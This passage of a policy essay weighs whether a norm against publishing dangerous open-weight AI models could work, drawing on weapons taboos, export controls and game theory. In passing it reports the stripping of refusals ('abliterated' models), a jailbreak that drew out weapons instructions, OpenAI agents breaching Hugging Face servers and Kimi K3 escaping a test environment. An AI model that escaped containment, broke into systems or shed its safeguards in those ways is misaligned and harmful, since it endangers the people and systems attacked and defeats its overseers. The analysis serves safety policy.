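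The result is impressive, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced Nvidia chips, which would cost around $140 if each chip rented for $4 an hour. A well-funded team could spend thousands of times as much. The models were also small by current standards, and the test measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a real-world attack.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. An added safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look up the information may not gain much from the model. That is less reassuring if the model is good at explaining difficult material or connecting scattered facts.

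OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biological material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on the details. Halving a dataset is much weaker than removing it, because a model can still learn from what remains.

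They also find that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. Cybersecurity is hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this, since removing cyber-related data lowered the model's score on the company's own benchmark by less than ten points.

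### Training that resists later changes

Developers also want to prevent anyone from retraining a finished model for harmful purposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous material withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. According to Tse and colleagues, these methods tend to hide the knowledge without removing it.

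Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make undoing it burdensome. Even a high cost may deter few people if they can share the altered model. If removing a safeguard cost $100,000 and 10,000 people downloaded the altered model, the cost would be $10 per person.

Researchers have also struggled to compare defences, because each team chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Laboratory tests may still miss what real attackers would try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how well these defences work in the real world as a major gap in the evidence.

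Altered models are already easy to find. CBS News found more than 8,000 on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The security company Mindgard also reported that, after a week's work and without retraining the model, it got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to give instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard sells protection against such attacks. Moonshot did not respond to CBS News.

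### OpenAI's worst-case test

Safeguards may not last, so a developer needs to know how dangerous its model would be without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

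The researchers trained the model until it almost never refused dangerous requests, while keeping its general abilities. They then made separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. For the biology version, they trained the model on specialist questions and improved its use of web searches. For the cybersecurity version, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, most from public competitions.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, the two scored about the same, and the altered gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The cyber training helped very little. No model, including o3, completed a simulated attack on a computer network without hints, mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor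 time management.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, so these scores support its similar verdict on the altered gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reached that verdict. OpenAI also gave its method to outside reviewers, including the model evaluation organisation METR (2025), which examined the method but not whether OpenAI should release the weights.

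This is far better evidence than a test of the unaltered model, but it partly depends on a forecast, because the software people use with gpt-oss will improve even though the published weights will never change. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software and acknowledge that they may have missed some of what the model can do. If someone later finds a way to make gpt-oss much more capable, OpenAI can't undo the release.

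### Hosting sites, cloud companies and chips

Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, which mainly hinders casual users, but many altered versions of a popular model would remain. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. Around 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face build on them, so a site that removed a Qwen model would also have to decide what to do about the many models derived from it.

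Companies that run open models for customers can check who those customers are, refuse some requests and close accounts, as a closed developer can. Many people use these services even when they could download the weights. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models, Chinese models processed about 61% of the text in mid-2026, according to the National Law Review. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers pay more attention to the firms that provide access. But an attacker can choose a careless provider, or rent chips from a cloud company that doesn't monitor what its customers run.

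The largest models need a lot of hardware, because a computer normally has to hold all the weights in memory. The memory required is roughly

$$M = N \times b,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bytes used to store each one. A model with two trillion parameters, somewhat smaller than Kimi K3, needs about 2,000 gigabytes at one byte each. That would fill at least 15 chips with 141 gigabytes apiece. Most individuals couldn't afford to buy them, but at $4 per chip they could rent all 15 for $60 an hour. The hardware limit is therefore much stronger if cloud companies check their customers.

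The limit barely applies to smaller models. A model with 35 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen model that Alibaba released in December, takes up about 17.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so it can fit on a good gaming card. It is much less capable than Kimi K3, but developers keep making models of a given size more capable. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, an ability that takes 16 chips today would take one chip four years from now. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level.

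### Export controls

Governments have more power over hosted models than over published weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and a similar US order could not have switched off the copies.

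*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, opens with the June order and concludes that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one because they can't be sent electronically. SiliconANGLE reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants export controls on powerful chips for both training and running models.

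Training a leading model takes a large concentration of chips for a long time, so chip controls can delay the next release. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and many suitable ones are already in data centres around the world. Controls can still prevent some large-scale misuse of existing models, but they can't stop a small group with a modest budget. They will become even less effective as smaller models catch up with larger ones.

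### Restraint among users

Before a release, restraint depends on a few well-known companies, and afterwards on a large number of users, many of them anonymous. A release gives the model simultaneously to all four groups of users that Tse and colleagues identify, which range from ordinary people who run models without modifying them to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's.

An army can threaten to answer gas with gas because it knows who its enemy is, but nobody can threaten an unknown user of a released model with retaliation in kind. Morrow found that reciprocity worked less well in war where individual soldiers could break the rules on their own. Users are even harder to restrain because they have no commanders. Reputation matters to companies and universities, but it has little effect on someone using a false name.

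Stigma is also weak so far. Governments that use poison gas usually deny it, whereas people openly publish models labelled "abliterated", meaning altered so that they don't refuse requests. They may have respectable reasons, because security researchers sometimes need such models. Researchers have also found models in circulation that were retrained specifically for crime, and it would be easier to build a norm against those.

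Even a very strong norm doesn't prevent all misuse. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Few acts attract more disgust or clearer criminal penalties, but some people still make these images when they have the tools and expect to avoid detection.

Restraint among users has one advantage over restraint among developers, because one person's misuse doesn't undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Suppose a million people have a model and 100 of them are willing to misuse it. If law and social pressure cut that number to 50, fraud and harassment might fall by half. The benefit is smaller for a catastrophe that a single person could cause. If each offender had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 63% to 39%, which is still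 far too high.

Investigators can help by tracing misuse to particular people, but open models are often passed among many people in several countries. Researchers are developing hidden marks that would link an altered model, or the text it produces, to its source. Tse and colleagues say such marks are harder to preserve in open models than in hosted ones.

### Can defenders catch up?

Defenders can use open weights too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' guardrails blocked some of the work because they misclassified analysis of the attack as an attack. According to CBS News, Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

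This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need models without strict guardrails. It is weaker evidence that everyone should have the weights, since a closed developer could give vetted investigators a less restricted version. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for that version, and it may not want to send sensitive data to another firm. The attack came from a closed developer's models. Lawfare notes that the developer, OpenAI, had turned off the models' safeguards for testing.

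The industry letter that Microsoft published argues more broadly that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Amodei disagrees that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely".

Who is right depends partly on how quickly defenders can fix the weaknesses that a model exposes. Suppose half the remaining vulnerable systems become safe every $d$ months, and defenders get access $t$ months before the public. The total exposure after release, measured in months of full vulnerability, is

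$$E = \frac{d}{\ln 2}\,2^{-t/d}.$$

The table compares fast and slow repairs with head starts of zero, eleven days and four months. Eleven days is the gap between hosted access and open weights for Kimi K3.

| Time to fix half the weaknesses | No head start | 11 days | 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 months | 34.6 | 34.3 | 30.8 |

Four months of staged access would prevent three-quarters of the exposure if repairs are fast, but only about a tenth if they are slow. The first row might describe software whose owners install updates promptly. Hospitals and factories often keep old equipment that nobody updates, so their exposure could last much longer than the formula implies.

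Defences against biological attacks look more like the second row. Vaccines take time to develop and manufacture, and a better AI model doesn't by itself provide more factories or hospital supplies. Transformer recommends stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used. But the gaps in screening that critics described after the horsepox experiment show how slowly such protection can spread, and a developer that publishes a biologically dangerous model can't count on that protection being ready in time.

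## Which features of weapons taboos survive the difference?

Some defences against misuse take years to build, so a release norm has to work mainly by preventing publication. Weapons taboos draw much of their strength from what happens after a violation, when people see the victims, investigators look for the attacker and other governments decide how to respond. Some of these supports also apply to a release norm, but others change or disappear.

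| Feature | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Changed | Anyone can see a publication, but only tests show whether the model was too dangerous |
| Stigma | Mostly lost for now | Many people admire openness |
| Professional or national identity | Changed | Developers and governments take pride in publishing |
| Reciprocity | Changed | Developers can make restraint conditional before a release, but have little to retaliate with afterwards |
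| Record of restraint | Lost unless developers disclose it | Outsiders rarely learn of a decision to withhold |
| Attribution | Kept, and often easier | Publishers normally put their names on releases |
| Visible victims | Mostly lost | Harm comes later, in scattered places, through other people's acts |
| Support from institutions | Kept within countries | Governments can test and license models before release, but no international body can |
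| Repair after a breach | Changed | The norm can recover for later models, but the released one stays public |

### Restraint that depends on a rival

A developer has no good way to retaliate once a rival has published dangerous weights, but it can say beforehand that it will hold back as long as the rival does. This can work without any threat if each developer would publish mainly because it fears the other will publish first.

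Suppose two developers have equivalent models. If both withhold the weights, each gets a payoff of 3, because both can keep selling hosted access and neither suffers from misuse. If only one publishes, it gets 2, the value of the publicity minus its share of the harm, and the other gets 0, because it loses customers and suffers from the misuse anyway. If both publish, each gets 1.

Let $p$ be the chance that the rival withholds. Withholding is then worth $3p$ on average, and publishing is worth $2p+(1-p)=1+p$. The developer does at least as well by withholding if

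$$3p \ge 1+p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player loses by cheating on a partner who cooperates, so it will cooperate if it is confident enough that its partner will too. But if publishing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the developer would do better by publishing no matter what it expected its rival to do, and only outside sanctions could restrain it.

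Confidence is also harder to sustain among many rivals, because any one of them can publish. With the original payoffs, a developer facing five rivals would need each to have at least an 87% chance of withholding, rising to 93% with nine rivals.

The weakness of conditional restraint is that a developer learns its rival has stopped holding back only when the weights are already public. Advance notice would help, and Moonshot gave some when it set a date for publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If developers promised one another sixty days' notice, a worried rival could ask for more tests or appeal to the publisher's government while the weights were still private. A developer could break that promise too, but skipping the notice would be an obvious violation, even if people disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

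After a breach, developers can apply the same condition to the next model. They would have to decide whether they could still trust the offender's promise, as governments had to with Syria.

### What outsiders can see

Identifying who released a model's weights can be easier than identifying who carried out a chemical attack. International investigators took three years to name the Syrian air force as the attacker in Ltamenah, while a developer that publishes weights usually announces the release itself, along with a licence and benchmark scores.

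Attacks using the published models are much harder to trace. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks established that 13 of the operations ran on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 12 on two DeepSeek models, but had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers were collecting intelligence for Chinese interests. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks in general harder to detect and punish. A norm about publishing therefore assigns responsibility for the release, which is easier to establish than responsibility for an attack.

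Knowing who published a model doesn't establish that its release caused the harm, though. The attackers in these operations appear to have compared the models and switched between them, so if one developer had withheld its weights, they might have used the other's. Also, when a model is leaked or uploaded anonymously, nothing in it identifies who released it.

The victims were scattered, and included semiconductor companies, human rights groups and an American teachers' union, where the attackers reached more than a million member records. A stolen membership record does not shock people as the pictures from Ghouta did. The researchers also found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and that AI increased the number of targets more than the sophistication of the attacks. A victim could as reasonably blame its own security as the model's developer. If a released model contributed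 to a disaster with many deaths, people might come to regard such releases with horror, but it would be too late to withhold that model.

Restraint is even less visible than harm. President Johnson could count 19 years without a nuclear attack because everyone would have noticed one. A year without a dangerous release is much weaker evidence of restraint, since outsiders don't know whether anybody had a dangerous model to publish. In the assurance game, this ignorance makes restraint less likely. A developer that sees its rivals' releases but never hears of their decisions not to release will underestimate $p$, and may publish even though the others would have held back.

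Developers could correct this by announcing when they have withheld a model's weights because tests showed it was dangerous, and by saying what the danger was. An independent tester could confirm the result without publishing the details. DeepSeek has promised a statement of risks and reasons for each model it releases, but a similar statement for each model it withholds would do more to strengthen the norm.

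Disclosure shows rivals what is possible and thieves what is worth stealing, so a company might reasonably wait some months before saying anything. Companies may also claim credit for caution when they had other motives. Alibaba, for example, kept the weights of its latest flagship private without a reported reason. Ding and Anderson note that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and given access to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic announced that restraint, but since it keeps the weights of its leading models private anyway, the case is weak evidence of whether a developer of open models would withhold one.

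### Openness as a competing norm

Many people think developers should share AI models, so a norm against publishing some of them has to compete with an older norm in favour of publishing. The taboo on poison gas has had little competition of this kind, because hardly anyone has ever thought that governments should share the gas with the world.

The industry letter of 24 July 2026 shows how much support the older norm has. The copy on Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. They compare open weights with the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that open weights let universities and small businesses build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices. They also argue that open weights allow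 more companies to compete, and let customers control their data and avoid depending on a single provider. Many of the signatories would profit from open weights, but they also appeal to fairness and independence, which gives their arguments a moral force that the commercial case for gas never had.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose prohibition, and want testing and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". They don't explain what counts as demonstrated. If someone has to suffer the harm first, the evidence will always come after the weights can no longer be retrieved. If a laboratory test in which an altered copy completes an attack is enough, the letter is compatible with a norm against releasing dangerous weights.

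Supporters of openness can be aware of its dangers. CrowdStrike signed the letter and later reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks. The argument also comes from outside the industry. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would favour companies with closed models at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

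Ben Brooks made a more detailed case against precaution in AI Frontiers in August 2025. He thinks governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and no milder measure would reduce it. They should consider how likely and how serious the harm is, and how confident anyone can be in that estimate. He argues that society would not restrict speech, groceries or electricity on speculative evidence, and shouldn't treat AI differently. Other people can also prevent harm at later stages. For example, banks can block payments and sellers can screen orders for dangerous materials.

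Brooks is right that vague rules burden open developers most. A company that hosts its model can adapt to a new liability or export rule, but a company that has already published the weights can change little. Part of his evidence is now out of date, though. He wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. A year later, one person or a small team used open models to attack 19 organisations, in many cases after typing little more than the target's address and a one-line goal.

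Brooks's demand for confident evidence is also least suitable for irreversible acts, because uncertainty is then a reason to wait and learn more. He partly accepts this. He says governments could, if necessary, require developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with official testers and record their reasons for publishing. A release norm needs much the same procedure. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the evaluators are unsure.

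Brooks also noticed that American companies were converging on an unspoken rule of keeping open models behind the frontier and their best models closed. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models, and Meta cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to hold back its most capable models. Brooks meant this as a criticism, but he was describing something close to an early release norm. The norm did not extend to Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of its launch in July 2026.

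Dario Amodei's reply to the industry letter, published by Anthropic, shows how little stigma a norm against releasing weights has to build on. He agrees with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He says this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to an army.

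Open weights matter for his second fear, that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help attackers quickly, while defenders would need years even in the best case. But he wants tests to determine how much danger open models add, and mentions research that may make them safer. Even a critic who sells closed models therefore objects only to open ones with dangerous capabilities. Open weights are unlikely to become disgraceful as a class, the way gas weapons did, and a norm that depended on that would probably fail.

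### Sovereignty and national pride

Governments outside the United States and China have their own reasons to want open weights. In October 2026, after China proposed its export controls, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft might be a shift in Beijing's longtime support for open models, with implications for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers.

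Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* gives figures from an index that Chilukuri co-authored. The index covers 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions, 50 of them to build language models. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both. More than half of the 40 therefore depend at least partly on weights that somebody else published.

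For these governments, it is an advantage that a release cannot be undone. Once they hold a model's weights, nobody else can switch it off the way Anthropic switched off two hosted models in June 2026. Irreversibility is also why a dangerous release is so serious, but a campaign for a release norm cannot condemn it without alienating the countries that rely on it for harmless models.

But holding a copy provides only limited independence. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. They would keep the current version but still need a Chinese company to publish the next. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* describes the same uncertainty for Indian businesses. China's commerce ministry says the proposed export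 controls would not cover access through websites and APIs, so foreigners could lose new weights but keep hosted access, which gives them less control.

National identity currently favours publishing weights in both the United States and China. The American signatories connect open weights with their country's leadership. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi Jinping has promoted open-source AI to developing countries, proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". Leaders once avoided using gas partly because they wanted their countries to be civilised, but a leader who wants his country to be generous or admired for its technology now has a reason to encourage releases.

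Professional identity may be easier to change. Most physicists in 1939 considered open publication part of being a scientist, but within about a year many were withholding results. Some AI researchers already talk about a limit. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and formerly of OpenAI, said in November 2026 that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level where they could do real harm. Özcan and colleagues propose that demonstrated safety, rather than ideology or commercial pressure, should decide how open a model is. Developers could adopt that standard and still be proud of publishing.

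### Does the comparison with weapons mislead?

A more basic objection is that model weights are general-purpose tools. Sarin has no medical use, but a model that helps a criminal find a software flaw also helps a hospital fix one, and people mostly use it for tasks like translation and homework. According to this objection, borrowing from weapons taboos would attach sarin's stigma to a technology that is more like electricity.

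The objection is correct about weights as a class, but weapons law also covers useful things. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and Syrian forces used it as a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its peaceful uses and forbids using it to poison people. This works because a government can watch large buyers and punish misuse. A developer that publishes weights enables every use at once, by people it can't identify, so it can't rely on the same distinction between peaceful and harmful uses.

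Controls on trade in centrifuge parts or dangerous pathogens are therefore a better comparison than a ban on using gas. Centrifuge parts and pathogens have legitimate uses, but governments still limit who can get them. Brooks accepts restrictions on technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible use. Yet one of his examples is export controls on intrusion software, which companies also use to test their defences. Societies sometimes restrict useful tools when the harm is serious enough and the restriction is narrow.

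A release norm can be narrow too, if it names specific dangerous capabilities. Developers might agree not to publish a model that could, with its safeguards removed, complete an attack on a well-defended network without human help, or guide a novice through making a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. General skill at programming or biology would not rule out publication, and developers could still publish nearly all open models.

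The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to find another way. The answer depends on how many others can supply the capability. A norm against release therefore achieves most for capabilities that no open model has yet, and very little for those that several already have.

China's draft export controls contain one line of this kind. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the AI capabilities the draft would ban from export outright include high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from closed test environments and self-replication. Kimi K3, which is exempt because its weights are already public, broke out of a test environment belonging to the UK's AI Security Institute. One escape doesn't amount to a high success rate,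 so it isn't clear that the ban would have covered K3 even without the exemption.

For other models, the draft relies on rough proxies for danger, which are easier to check. ChinaTalk explains their weaknesses. A company could keep its model just under the limit of two trillion parameters. Rankings of the top ten models disagree with one another, and one proposed measure, how heavily people use a model, could catch a popular but fairly weak one.

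### What the tests would have to decide

A norm about model capabilities depends on tests, unlike the rule against nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that an open model that clears "a badly drawn line" will spread around the world.

Suppose developers test 100 models in a year, five of which are dangerous. The test has a 90% chance of flagging each dangerous model and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. On average it flags 14 models, about two-thirds of them harmless. There is also a 41% chance that at least one dangerous model passes, and a developer who then publishes its weights can't undo the release.

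A stricter pass mark might catch 98% of dangerous models but flag 30% of harmless ones. The chance of missing at least one dangerous model would fall to about 10%, but developers would have to withhold or retest 28 or 29 harmless models a year, and defenders of openness would have good reason to complain. These numbers are invented. Real testers don't know their error rates, because they rarely find out how dangerous a model would have been if determined attackers had obtained it.

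Testers have a reason to keep their exact questions private, because developers could use published ones to train models to avoid the failing answers without making them safer. But then a developer can't be sure where the line is, and other companies can't check whether that developer crossed it. Independent testers would reduce the problem by publishing their general method and the result, but not the questions. Developers and governments would still have to trust the testers, and rivals would find this hardest.

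### Could rivals agree on a rule?

International institutions did much to sustain the taboo on chemical weapons. No equivalent of the OPCW and its inspectors oversees the release of model weights. The European Commission and some national bodies can test models, and China may soon require licences, but nobody has authority over both American and Chinese developers. A shared norm would need the two governments to cooperate.

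The US and China have begun to talk about AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying on 24 September that the first dialogue had taken place within the two countries' trade negotiations. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the main result of the presidents' meeting that week was an agreement to set up a channel on AI safety. In a speech in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let each side warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that quotes him directly.

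The incident channel would mostly help after something had gone wrong. The exchange on testing is more relevant to a release norm, because it could give the two countries a common way to measure how dangerous a model is. Without a shared measure, each will suspect the other of setting the release threshold to favor its own companies.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the talks, but neither side announced a breakthrough. That day, Trump told a summit of Pacific countries that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A day later he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no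 details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The most specific agreement concerns the use of AI in war. Bessent said both presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This rule is simple to state but very hard for outsiders to check. A rule against releasing dangerous weights would be easier to check because everyone can see a publication, but the two sides would first have to agree on which models are too dangerous.

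China would also give up more than the United States by promising not to publish such models. The leading American models are mostly closed already, so their developers would lose little. Chinese companies have built their international reputation on open weights. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI when the first dialogue took place. Bessent made an American proposal harder to trust when he called his country's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

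Still, Beijing has reasons of its own to limit some releases. According to CNAS, Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a ministry spokesperson defends the October draft as a way to stop non-state actors from using AI against critical infrastructure and government systems. Charles Li, an analyst at the security organisation TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets.

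Restraint for selfish reasons can still become a norm, as the nuclear record suggests. If Chinese companies withhold the weights of their most dangerous models because of an export ban, and American companies withhold theirs to sell hosted access, the immediate result is much the same. This restraint would become a shared norm once each side told the other that it expected such weights to be withheld and objected when a company released them.

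A release norm is in one way easier for governments to accept than disarmament, because neither country would have to give up a capability, only to keep its companies from releasing it. But other countries would resent the two strongest powers keeping the best models for themselves. There was the same resentment over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its drafters offered states without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology. Countries that now build on open weights would probably want something comparable, such as hosted access that no foreign government could suddenly cut off, or strong open models without the restricted capabilities.
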